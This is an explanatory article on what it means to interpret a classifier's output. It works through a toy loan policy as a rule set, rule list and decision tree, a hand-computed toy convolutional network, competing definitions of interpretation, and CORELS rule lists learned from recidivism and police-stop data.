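# What it means to interpret a model's output: rule sets, small decision trees and convolutional networks compared

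## What are rule sets, decision trees and convolutional networks?

Rule sets, decision trees and convolutional neural networks are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed number of categories. A classifier might decide whether a loan applicant is a good risk, or whether a photograph shows a cat. The three kinds differ greatly in how easily a person can find out why they put an input in a particular category. Anyone who can follow a short questionnaire can follow a short rule set, but a convolutional network may contain tens of millions of learned numbers, with no labels to say what each one means. Interpretable machine learning studies this difference. In that field, interpreting an output roughly means mapping it into terms a person understands.

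### Classifiers and training

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define a classifier as a function *b* that takes the values of *m* features and returns a label. A feature is one input variable, such as a person's income or the brightness of one pixel. For a case with feature values *x*, *b*(*x*) is the predicted label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The definition doesn't specify how *b* gets from *x* to the label, so a giant lookup table would also count as a classifier.

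Training means using examples to choose *b*. The learner, a second function, takes *n* past cases with their correct labels and returns a classifier. The result depends on which family of functions the learner may choose from and how it measures error. For a neural network, the family is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on medical imaging, describes the task as a search for the weights Θ* that minimise a loss L(X, Θ), which measures how far the predictions for the training cases X are from the known labels.

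For a decision tree, the family is the set of possible trees. Most algorithms since the 1980s have built the tree greedily. They pick the test that best separates the labels, split the cases by it, and repeat within each part. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that these algorithms never go back to repair a bad split. Newer methods compare whole trees and minimise the error plus a fixed penalty for every leaf. In either case, the thresholds and the order of the tests come from data, so a learned tree may look just like a policy that a committee wrote even if nobody intended any of its rules.

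### One loan policy in three forms

Suppose that training on a bank's past loans has produced a policy with three features: yearly income, the number of payments the applicant missed in the last two years, and whether the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). As a rule set, the policy has two rules and a default:

```
IF income is 30,000 or more AND missed payments are 0 or 1  THEN approve
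IF income is below 30,000   AND there is a guarantor        THEN approve
Default: refuse
```

A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Swapping the two rules changes nothing, and each is true of the policy when read alone. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) formally defines a rule set, which it calls a "decision set", as a set of terms plus a default label for cases to which no term applies. Each term is a set of conditions that must all hold. The size of the set is the total number of conditions in its terms plus one for the default, so this policy has size five.

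For example, an applicant who earns 42,000, has missed one payment and has no guarantor meets both conditions of the first rule, so the label is "approve". The second rule does not apply.

The same policy as a rule list:

```
IF income is below 30,000 AND there is a guarantor  THEN approve
ELSE IF income is below 30,000                      THEN refuse
ELSE IF missed payments are 0 or 1                  THEN approve
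ELSE refuse
```

The rules in a rule list are checked in order, and the first one that matches decides the label. The applicant with 42,000 fails the income condition in the first and second lines, then matches the third, which gives "approve". The third line is shorter than the matching rule in the rule set, but "missed payments are 0 or 1, so approve" is false when read alone, because the second line refuses an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 20,000 and no guarantor. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, therefore hold that the explanation of a prediction from a rule list must include every rule before the one that matched.

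And as a decision tree of depth two, which means that no path contains more than two tests:

```
Is income below 30,000?
  yes: Is there a guarantor?
         yes: approve
         no:  refuse
  no:  Are missed payments 0 or 1?
         yes: approve
         no:  refuse
```

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features, where each path ends in a leaf that carries the label. For the same applicant, the first test gives "no", the test about missed payments gives "yes", and the leaf is "approve". The guarantor test is on the other branch, so it is not used.

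All three forms give the same label for each of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three yes-or-no tests. Translating between the forms is mechanical. As Rudin and colleagues explain, a rule list is a tree that grows on only one side, and listing a tree's paths from root to leaf turns it into a rule list. The leaves also make up a rule set. The loan tree has four leaves. The rule set above keeps the two that approve, and the default covers the other two.

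A tree divides possible applicants into regions that do not overlap, so exactly one leaf applies to each case. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) counts this in favour of trees because they need no vote among competing rules. Rules in a set, however, can conflict. If the bank added "IF missed payments are 4 or more THEN refuse", a low earner with a guarantor and four missed payments would satisfy two rules with opposite labels.

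Learning algorithms often settle such conflicts by ranking the rules, for example by accuracy, and following the highest-ranked rule that applies. Yang and van Leeuwen object that the ranking is a hidden order. In their example, a model predicts flu because the patient has a fever, while a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery from blood in the stool. A full explanation of the flu prediction then has to mention that the patient had no blood in the stool. Their method uses no ranking. When two rules partly overlap, it estimates the probability of each label from all the training cases that either rule covers. When one rule covers only a subset of the other's cases, it treats the narrower rule as an exception.

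Even in a rule set without conflicts, the default depends on all the other rules. Under the loan policy, a single rule is enough to explain an approval, but a refusal means that neither rule applied. To explain a refusal, the bank therefore has to go through the whole set, which is easy when there are only two rules.

### How a convolutional network computes a label

For an image, the features are pixel values. A convolutional network, or CNN, passes small grids of weights, called filters, over these values. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic step: lay the filter over a patch of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and add up the products. Then shift the filter by one position and do it again. This operation is convolution. (Signal engineers would call it cross-correlation, but the distinction does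 not matter when the weights are learned.)

Here is a four-by-four-pixel picture of a bright vertical stripe on a dark background, with a three-by-three filter beside it. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 9 for white.

```
Picture          Filter
1  7  8  2       -1  0  1
0  8  9  1       -1  0  1
2  7  8  0       -1  0  1
1  8  9  1
```

With the filter over the top left corner, the middle column of the patch counts for nothing, because its weights are zero. The right column contributes 8 + 9 + 8 = 25 and the left column takes away 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The output is 22. In general, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the output at position (*i*, *j*) as

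Y(*i*, *j*) = Σ X(*i*+*u*, *j*+*v*) · W(*u*, *v*) + *b*,

where X is the image, W the filter, the sum runs over all positions (*u*, *v*) in the filter, and *b* is here one more learned number, the bias, which the example sets to zero.

A three-by-three filter fits into a four-by-four picture in four places, so the full output is a two-by-two grid. The next step applies the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

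```
After the filter     After ReLU
22  -19              22  0
23  -21              23  0
```

The grid on the right is a feature map. Here "feature" means a pattern in the image, not an input variable. A high value in the map usually marks a place where the filter's pattern occurs. This filter gives a high value where the image changes from dark to bright, going from left to right. At the stripe's other edge, the image changes from bright to dark, so the sum is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

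Many networks follow convolution with pooling, which shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block. Applied to the whole two-by-two map, it leaves 23, which shows that the picture contains a dark-to-bright edge but not where the edge is. Discarding the position is partly deliberate, since it makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

A scoring layer turns such numbers into a label. Suppose the network has a second filter, the mirror image of the first, with the signs reversed. On the same picture, it gives 21 after ReLU and pooling. Suppose also that the score for "stripe" is the sum of the two pooled numbers minus 30, and the score for "single edge" is the first number minus the second. The picture scores 23 + 21 − 30 = 14 for "stripe" and 23 − 21 = 2 for "single edge", so the network labels it "stripe". A picture that is dark on the left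 half and bright on the right would give zero for the mirrored filter, and "single edge" would have the higher score.

Real networks work the same way at a much larger scale, with weights learned in training rather than chosen by a person. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a three-by-three filter on it has 27 weights and a bias. A layer contains many filters and produces one feature map for each. Each filter in the next layer runs over all of these maps together, so a three-by-three filter that follows a layer with 64 filters has 576 weights. Each of its outputs depends on a five-by-five patch of the original image, and the patch widens with every further layer. The layers need ReLU or another non-linear step between them, because otherwise several layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one.

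After training, early filters tend to detect simple patterns such as edges, and later filters more complex ones. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with visualisations that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, in which the late filters look rather like whole objects. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* describes the same progression, from edges through textures and parts to objects. Researchers have observed this tendency in trained networks, but the formula doesn't require it, and no filter is labelled with the pattern it detects.

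CNNs dominated image classification for most of the decade after 2012. Vision transformers are now widely used too. They cut the image into square patches and calculate, for each image, how much each patch should count for every other patch. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Attentive Convolution* that transformers have rapidly supplanted CNNs, but that many of the best recent transformers have convolutions built in. Their own purely convolutional network has 27 million parameters and reaches 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. *Convolutional Neural Nets vs Vision Transformers* (2025) found that a CNN and a larger transformer both scored 93% on a small collection of astronomical pictures in five classes. This is only one data set, but the result is consistent with CNNs remaining in ordinary use.

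### Features with names and features without

The loan tree and a CNN differ most obviously in size, but they also differ in their inputs, and would even if the network were tiny. "Income", "missed payments" and "guarantor" are words that applicants and loan officers already use, so they can understand a condition on one of them without seeing the rest of the model. Rudin and colleagues distinguish tables, where each feature is meaningful, from images, where a single pixel "is not useful on its own".

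The stripe picture shows why. The second pixel in the second row has brightness 8. If the stripe moves one column to the right, that pixel drops to 0, though anyone would describe the picture the same way. By contrast, an applicant whose income drops from 42,000 to 24,000 has had a real change of circumstances. It is easy to write a rule about pixels, such as "IF pixel (2, 2) is above 5 AND pixel (2, 4) is below 3 THEN stripe". This rule has the same grammar as the loan rules and gives the right answer on the original picture, but it fails when the stripe moves, and even where it works, a reader can't learn from it what a stripe is.

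Brevity alone will not make an image model understandable. Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would call a model of natural images interpretable because it used only a few pixels. The same applies to vision transformers, whose patches also consist of pixel values.

Tabular data is not always easier for people to understand than images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) claims only that the features of tabular data are often comprehensible to people. "Often" seems right, because a column of anonymised codes or a score computed by another program may be as opaque as a pixel. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that people may find images and texts even easier to understand than tables. They attribute the difficulty with images to converting them into lists of numbers for the algorithm.

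### Local and global

Guidotti and colleagues call interpretability global when a person can follow a model's entire logic and the reasoning behind every possible outcome, and local when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) draws the same distinction, but also includes the effect of small changes in the input in local interpretability.

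For the applicant with an income of 42,000, the local account is that income was at least 30,000 and missed payments were no more than one. These conditions fully explain this applicant's decision but not a low earner's. The global account is the whole tree. The local account is a single path through it, so it can never contain more conditions than the tree has levels. Each decision may therefore have a short explanation even in a tree with hundreds of leaves.

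To label one image, a CNN runs every filter over every position, so a single prediction involves practically all the weights. An explanation of that prediction short enough to read has to come from an additional method, usually a heatmap, which is a picture that scores the regions of the image by their importance to the prediction.

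## What does it mean to interpret a model's output?

An applicant refused under the loan policy can read the conditions behind the refusal, but the stripe network's label comes with a score of 14, from which a reader can learn almost nothing. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, were writing about networks when they defined interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". The class is abstract because the network represents it only as a neuron in the last layer, a unit that outputs one number, and people cannot look at a neuron. The domain that people can make sense of is usually the kind of input the network takes, such as images.

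Their examples of readable domains are images, which a person can look at, and texts, which a person can read. Their unreadable domains are abstract vector spaces, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words in a language program), and inputs made up of undocumented features. The loan data would become unreadable in this sense if the bank lost the column headings and had only *x*1, *x*2 and *x*3.

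Montavon and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for the collection of features, in a readable domain, that contributed to the decision in a given example. When a network labels a photograph "boat", a heatmap that marks the pixels that support that label is an explanation. For the applicant who earns 42,000, the explanation would be income and missed payments, but not the guarantor. The loan tree supplies more than this list of features, because it also shows the thresholds and that both conditions had to hold.

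The definitions are also deliberately limited to trained networks and to what Montavon and colleagues call functional understanding, which concerns how a network's outputs relate to its inputs rather than how it works internally.

### Interpreting a class by building a picture

Activation maximisation is their main method for interpreting a whole class. It searches for the input that makes the network respond most strongly, and offers that input as a prototype of the class. In its simplest form, the search looks for the image *x* that maximises

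log *p*(*c* | *x*) − λ‖*x*‖²,

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the network assigns to class *c* for the image *x*, ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A computer calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the total, nudges all the pixels accordingly, and repeats this until the total stops rising.

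The stripe network is small enough to do this by hand, with its "stripe" score in place of the log probability. Each of its two filters can give at most 27, from three pixels of brightness 9 minus three of brightness 0, so the highest possible score is 27 + 27 − 30 = 24. With a small penalty on brightness, two kinds of picture tie for first place (leaving aside versions in which a bright column sits one row lower):

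```
Bright stripe      Dark stripe
0  9  9  0         9  0  0  9
0  9  9  0         9  0  0  9
0  9  9  0         9  0  0  9
0  0  0  0         0  0  0  0
```

The bottom row is dark because light there would increase the penalty without raising the score. The picture on the left is unsurprising, but the one on the right scores just as highly, because the network only detects whether each kind of edge is present, and pooling discards their order. Someone who had read only the network's label would probably not have guessed this.

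The simple version works less well on real photographs. Montavon and colleagues report that the prototypes are mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, and that many look unnatural even though the network responds strongly to them. One remedy replaces the penalty with log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) comes from a second model, the "expert", which estimates how probable an image is among real ones. By Bayes' rule, log *p*(*c* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*) equals log *p*(*x* | *c*) plus a constant, so the search finds the most likely image for the class, up to errors in the two models. Another remedy searches over the inputs to a generator, a network already trained to produce realistic images. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the classifier assigned the prototypes from all three versions to their classes with full certainty, but only those made with an expert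 or a generator were sharp and realistic.

The realism therefore comes from the second model. Montavon and colleagues warn that if the expert fits its own data too closely, it can hide the classifier's failures. An expert trained only on bright stripes would rule out the dark one above, which is the more informative of the two for someone checking the network.

A single prototype may also not be enough, since a class can have several unrelated peaks, as "stripe" does here. One could tie the search to a particular image, but the closer the prototype gets to a copy of that image, the less informative it becomes. Montavon and colleagues therefore ask which features of a given image make it an example of the class, rather than what a good example looks like. They call the answer an explanation. It is usually a heatmap, which several methods compute by tracing the score back to the pixels.

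### Other accounts of interpretation

Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object that the definition runs in the wrong direction, because human interpretation generally starts from something concrete, such as an image or a text, and ends in something more abstract, broadly called meaning. They keep the idea of a mapping but attach it to an interpreter, or "bearer", *b*, whose interpretation function *f* maps a set of inputs to a set of possible meanings. A person who sorts tweets into sarcastic and not sarcastic applies such a function, and so does an image classifier. On this account, the network's label "stripe" is already an interpretation of the picture, and the researcher's job is to characterise the function that produced it.

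They seem right about ordinary usage, since a radiologist interprets a scan by going from the image to a diagnosis. But an older technical usage goes in the opposite direction. *Meaningful Models* (Condry, 2016) notes that in formal logic, an interpretation maps a formal construct to the entities and relations it represents. For image models, the two directions are also less opposed than they look, because both mappings occur, one after the other. Activation maximisation turns the label into a picture, and then a person puts the picture into words. Montavon's definition covers only the first step, which the computer does.

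Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, want an interpretation to be in words, or close to it. They start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), adapted from a dictionary entry, by which a model is interpretable if someone can explain it to people, or show it to them, in understandable terms. They then make both "explain" and "understandable terms" more specific. An explanation should ideally be a logical if-then rule, or something that can be turned into one. Understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task, so for images they suggest image patches or visual concepts such as colours, textures, parts and objects. They rank kinds of explanation by explanatory power, with rules at the top, followed by accounts of what a network's hidden neurons stand for, then heatmaps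 and other importance scores, and finally examples. They say a heatmap is strictly an incomplete explanation, because the viewer has to supply the sentence "the model predicted this because of that part".

The ranking is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence that rule sets are easier to interpret than networks, because the definition already makes rules the ideal. The definition does usefully separate form from vocabulary. For example, the pixel rule for the stripe picture has the form that Zhang and colleagues recommend but doesn't use the vocabulary they recommend.

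Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start instead from the philosophy of science and argue that neural networks already have explanations. Anyone with enough patience can deduce the output from the weights, the input values and the rule that the output is the highest-scoring class. A long deduction is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. On their account, interpreting means starting with one explanation and producing another that is easier to understand.

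For the stripe picture, the explanation is the arithmetic that gives "stripe" the higher score. One interpretation of it is that the picture contains changes from dark to bright and from bright to dark. In a medical example from Erasmus and colleagues, an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue contains a variable *v*, and the interpretation replaces it with "radiologically white tissue". One can also interpret an explanation by explaining fewer cases, approximating it with a simpler explanation, or restating it in an equivalent form.

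A person may understand one of two equivalent statements and not the other. This matters for models because a rule set and a network could in principle compute the same function. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, not of the particular numbers in it.

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) try to define interpretation formally. They use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to draw a model as a diagram of variables connected by processes. An interpretation is a partial mapping that labels these variables and processes with "human-friendly" terms. One of their examples predicts how slippery the ground outside a house is. The abstract part of the interpretation names the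 variables (season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness) and the processes, so that the step from season to rain becomes "average rainfall". The concrete part gives meanings to values, such as "on" for a sprinkler value of 1. Both parts are necessary because a value of 0.5 means something different for brightness than for size.

In this framework, an interpretation is complete when every variable and every process has a label. Interpreting the loan tree this way takes almost no extra work. A neural network also has a diagram, but most of its internal parts usually have no labels. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally define what makes a term human-friendly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe interpretation as a function from the space of a model's inputs and internal values to a space of human concepts.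 They accept that this function may fail to explain some of what the model does and will inevitably miss some human concepts.

Labels alone don't show that the labelling is any good. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose checking it by comparing two routes to a result. Suppose the loan data reach the model as codes, with 0 for an applicant's low income and 1 for having a guarantor. We can run the model on the codes and translate its output, "1", into "approve", or we can translate the codes into "low income, has a guarantor" and let a person who knows the policy work out the decision. The model is interpretable to that person, under that translation, if both routes give the same result for every possible input, and partially interpretable if they agree only for some. A translation that turned both guarantor codes into "has a guarantor"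 would fail the check, because the person could no longer tell an approval from a refusal.

The check takes eight comparisons for the loan policy, one for each combination of answers, but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a picture of ten by ten pixels that are each either black or white. No one could make that many comparisons, though the number is far smaller than the number of atoms in the observable universe, not larger as Barbiero and colleagues write. They propose replacing the pixels with a much smaller set of concepts that preserves the information relevant to the task, and checking the translation on those.

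*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, differs most from Montavon's account. In the report, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is what the output means for the user's purposes. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. For a refused applicant, the interpretation might be "find a guarantor". People often want an interpretation of this kind, but it depends on their goals as well as on the model, so two applicants could correctly interpret the same refusal in different ways.

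### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a single concept. Some researchers call a model interpretable if they can extract useful information from it after training, such as a prototype or a heatmap. Others mean that the model is transparent, so that a person can understand how it works. Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

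A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan tree is simulatable because it requires two questions per applicant. The toy stripe network is too, although working through the 72 multiplications for its two filters would be tedious. Simulatability therefore depends on a model's size rather than on whether it is a tree or a convolutional network, and Lipton points out that large trees aren't simulatable either. People's impressions seem to depend on size too, since according to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) they perceive a model as more interpretable when they feel they could code it by hand.

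Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton notes that this requires individually interpretable inputs, which disqualifies models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. It also seems to disqualify models that work on pixels. The stripe network is a mixed case, because a person can say what each filter detects but not what the brightness of pixel (2, 2) stands for.

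Lipton also warns against trusting an intuitive reading of part of a model too readily. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A reader who looked only at a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

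Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that there was no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee matters much more to a bank that retrains its model every month without human oversight than to an applicant, who can follow the loan tree without knowing which algorithm built it.

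### A picture is readable, a pixel is not

These accounts leave open whether images are already in terms people can understand. Montavon and colleagues count them as a readable domain because people can look at them, and Tull and colleagues likewise allow each image in a collection to have a concrete interpretation. But Zhang and colleagues list pixels as raw input that must still be converted into understandable terms, and Kim and colleagues say that pixel values do not correspond to the high-level concepts that people easily understand. Blandfort and colleagues think that if the colour of a single pixel correlated with the output "dog", the finding would be hard to make sense of, and quite likely a statistical accident or the result of a flaw in the training data.

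Both sides have a point, because one means whole pictures and the other means their elements. The difference hardly arises with text, since a single highlighted word, such as "refund" in an email, means something by itself.

For the purpose of interpretation, a concept has to be a category that people already use. Barbiero and colleagues give a broader, formal definition, in which a concept pairs a set of descriptions with a set of objects, such that the descriptions pick out exactly those objects and the objects have exactly those descriptions in common. The word "red" and the collection of red things are an example. "Pixel (2, 2) is above 5" also picks out a definite collection of pictures, so it could belong to a concept in this sense once someone added it to the vocabulary, even though nobody sorts pictures that way or has a name for the result.

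When a method presents an interpretation as a picture, the viewer has to infer such a category from it, and the method has no control over that inference. Suppose an engineer shows a colleague only the bright-stripe prototype from the toy network. The colleague will probably conclude that the network detects bright stripes on a dark background, and will expect it to reject a dark stripe on a bright background. That conclusion is wrong, even though the prototype is a correct solution to the search problem. On this view, we can keep Montavon's definition, but the value of a mapping into images depends on how people interpret them.

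### Four tests for an interpretation

The accounts differ on the direction of the mapping and on vocabulary, but they largely overlap on what counts as a failure. Most of the overlap concerns whether people understand the terms, whether the mapping is faithful to what the model computes, whether it is complete, and how many predictions it covers. The loan policy can illustrate all four. It refuses an applicant with an income of 24,000, no missed payments and no guarantor.

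If the bank's letter gives the reason as "*x*1 = 0 and *x*3 = 0", it is exact but useless to a reader who doesn't know what the variables mean. An explanation has to use terms its reader understands. A loan officer knows what a guarantor is, but a first-time borrower may need the definition. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) lists among the institute's draft principles that explanations should be meaningful or understandable to individual users, and Broniatowski tells designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" Whether a model passes this test therefore depends on the audience as well as the model.

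Faithfulness is the degree to which an interpretation accurately describes what the model computes. The NIST draft includes it as the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output. Suppose that, in the bank's records, the low earners without a guarantor happen to be exactly the applicants under 25. The reason "you are under 25" would fit every one of those refusals, and everyone would understand it. But it would be false, because the policy has no feature for age, and it would mislead the next applicant who turns 25 and applies again. Using understandable terms can also conflict with faithfulness in practice. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a delicate trade-off between an interpretable model and a less interpretable stand-in that represents the original model's behaviour better.

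The reason "your income is below 30,000" is better, since it is readable and the policy does test income. But it is not complete, because you cannot work out the output from it alone. The policy approves low earners who have a guarantor. "Your income is below 30,000 and you have no guarantor" is complete, because the policy refuses everyone who fits that description, however many payments they have missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose an experiment called forward simulation that measures something close to completeness. People receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

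Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make a similar requirement a premise of their theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, where a model's concepts should fully determine its output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Their other premises are that the model and the user agree on what each concept means, and that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason about. They describe the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, which they aim to answer with their theory. Completeness probably shouldn't be an absolute requirement, since Kim and colleagues accept mappings with gaps, and an incomplete reason can still be useful if the reader knows it is incomplete.

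The remaining test is scope. The two-condition reason covers this applicant and every other low earner without a guarantor. Zhang and colleagues call such a reason semi-local, meaning that it falls between an account of one case and an account of the whole model. The full rule set covers everyone. Which of these a person needs depends on the purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that justifying one decision, such as a rejected loan, requires the reasons for that decision, while detecting bias may require knowledge of the general pattern. The refused applicant can check the letter against a payslip and needs nothing more. A regulator would want the full rule set, because only it reveals that an applicant with an income of 29,000, a perfect payment record and no guarantor is refused, while one with 31,000 and a missed payment gets the loan.

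## Why can a short set of rules serve as its own interpretation?

The loan policy is fictional, but learning algorithms do produce models of about that size from real data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

```
IF age is 18 to 20 AND sex is male                    THEN predict arrest
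ELSE IF age is 21 to 23 AND prior offences are 2 or 3 THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF prior offences are more than 3                THEN predict arrest
ELSE predict no arrest
```

A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules in the records of about 6,900 defendants from 2013 and 2014. The newsroom ProPublica had collected the records for an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

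Anyone can apply the model by hand. Here are five invented defendants:

| Defendant | Rules that match | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 19, no prior offences | Men aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| Woman, 19, no prior offences | None | No arrest |
| Woman, 22, two prior offences | Ages 21 to 23 with two or three offences | Arrest |
| Man, 40, three prior offences | None | No arrest |
| Man, 20, five prior offences | Men aged 18 to 20; more than three offences | Arrest |

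By working through cases like these by hand, a reader can find oddities in a few minutes and object to them. For a woman with three prior offences, the list predicts "no arrest" at 20, "arrest" from 21 to 23, and "no arrest" again from 24. Her real risk is unlikely to rise and fall like this. This inconsistency probably exists because CORELS penalises each extra rule when it compares lists, and a rule for so few people would not have improved accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

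All three rules predict arrest, so their order doesn't affect the prediction. In any of the six possible orders, the model predicts arrest if at least one rule matches and no arrest otherwise. We can therefore delete every "ELSE" before an "IF" and read the list as a rule set, in which each rule is true by itself. For example, the model predicts arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences, whatever their age or sex. The order only affects which rule a program would report for someone who matches two, such as the man of 20 with five prior offences. Either rule is a correct reason, and his prediction will stay the same when he turns 21. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CORELS, reports that the program sometimes produces lists like this by coincidence, since nothing in its design requires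 them.

Like a refusal under the loan policy, a prediction of "no arrest" takes more reading because every rule has to fail. Two facts show that they all fail for the 19-year-old woman. The rule for young men doesn't apply because she is female, and the other two don't apply because she has no prior offences.

### When the order matters

Angelino and colleagues also trained CORELS on New York police records, to predict whether officers who frisked someone would find a weapon. In one of the resulting lists, the order does matter:

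```
IF the stop reason is a suspicious object   THEN predict weapon
ELSE IF the location is transit authority   THEN predict weapon
ELSE IF the location is housing authority   THEN predict no weapon
ELSE IF the borough is Manhattan            THEN predict weapon
ELSE predict no weapon
```

The Manhattan rule is false when read alone. If police stop someone on housing authority property in Manhattan and there is no suspicious object, the housing rule matches first and the prediction is "no weapon". Swapping the two rules would change the prediction for every such stop. Written out in full, the Manhattan rule has four conditions: no suspicious object, not on transit property, not on housing property, and in Manhattan.

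A reader who only wants the label can shorten this. The rules about objects and transit also predict a weapon, so "in Manhattan and not on housing property" is enough. The shortcut fails when rules give probabilities. In a flight-delay example from *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024), one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large hubs a 35% chance. If the snow rule comes first in a list, the 35% applies only to those evening departures that do not leave in winter snow, a restriction the printed rule omits.

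The rule that matched may not even be the most useful reason. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show this with abstract variables, but a lending policy (slightly different from the earlier one) can have the same structure:

```
IF income is below 30,000 AND there is no guarantor  THEN refuse
ELSE IF missed payments are 0 or 1                   THEN approve
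ELSE refuse
```

An applicant with a low income, no guarantor and four missed payments matches the top rule. But the missed payments alone would have led to a refusal, because the only rule that approves anyone requires at most one. If the bank quoted only the matching rule, the applicant might find a guarantor, and the bank would refuse again.

"Four missed payments" is a sufficient reason here because it fixes the output whatever the other features are. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary conditions is NP-hard for rule lists, so no known method is fast in every case. But in their experiments, standard logic solvers found such reasons very efficiently for the kind of rule lists people use in practice.

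### How CORELS finds its list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of rules,

where the training error is the share of training cases that the list labels wrongly, and λ is a small number that the user sets. The default at the end does not count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, each rule costs as much as mislabelling 1% of the training cases, so an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. With the 6,217 defendants in a typical Broward training set, this is about 62 people.

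Suppose that a list of three rules mislabels 33% of the cases and a list of four mislabels 32.4%. If each rule adds a penalty of λ = 0.01 to the error rate, the shorter list has the lower total, 0.36 against 0.364. At λ = 0.005, the longer list has the lower total, 0.344 against 0.345. The user's choice of λ therefore partly determines how many rules there are to read, and it also affects their stability. At λ = 0.005, Angelino and colleagues got nearly the same rules from ten overlapping portions of the Broward data, but with smaller values the lists grew longer and varied more.

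There are too many possible rule lists to check every one. CORELS builds its lists from about 122 ready-made conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange up to ten of them. Angelino and colleagues estimate that a laptop would need 21 million years to check them all.

CORELS avoids this problem by ruling out many lists at once. It builds each list from the top, and because the first matching rule decides the label, later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Every list that starts with the same rules therefore scores at least the error from those rules plus their penalty. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36 and λ is 0.01. If two opening rules already mislabel 35% of all cases, any list that begins with them scores at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so CORELS can discard all such lists without evaluating them.

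Several refinements make the search faster. If two openings contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same people for later rules to classify, so CORELS keeps only the better one. Some defendants have identical features but different outcomes. Any list must mislabel at least the smaller group among them, which raises the minimum possible score. When Angelino and colleagues switched off this last refinement, the search ran out of memory before finishing. With all the refinements on, CORELS examined 28 million openings, which they said takes about 36 seconds on a laptop. It usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest proving that no better one existed. The proof is complete when no remaining opening could lead to a lower score.

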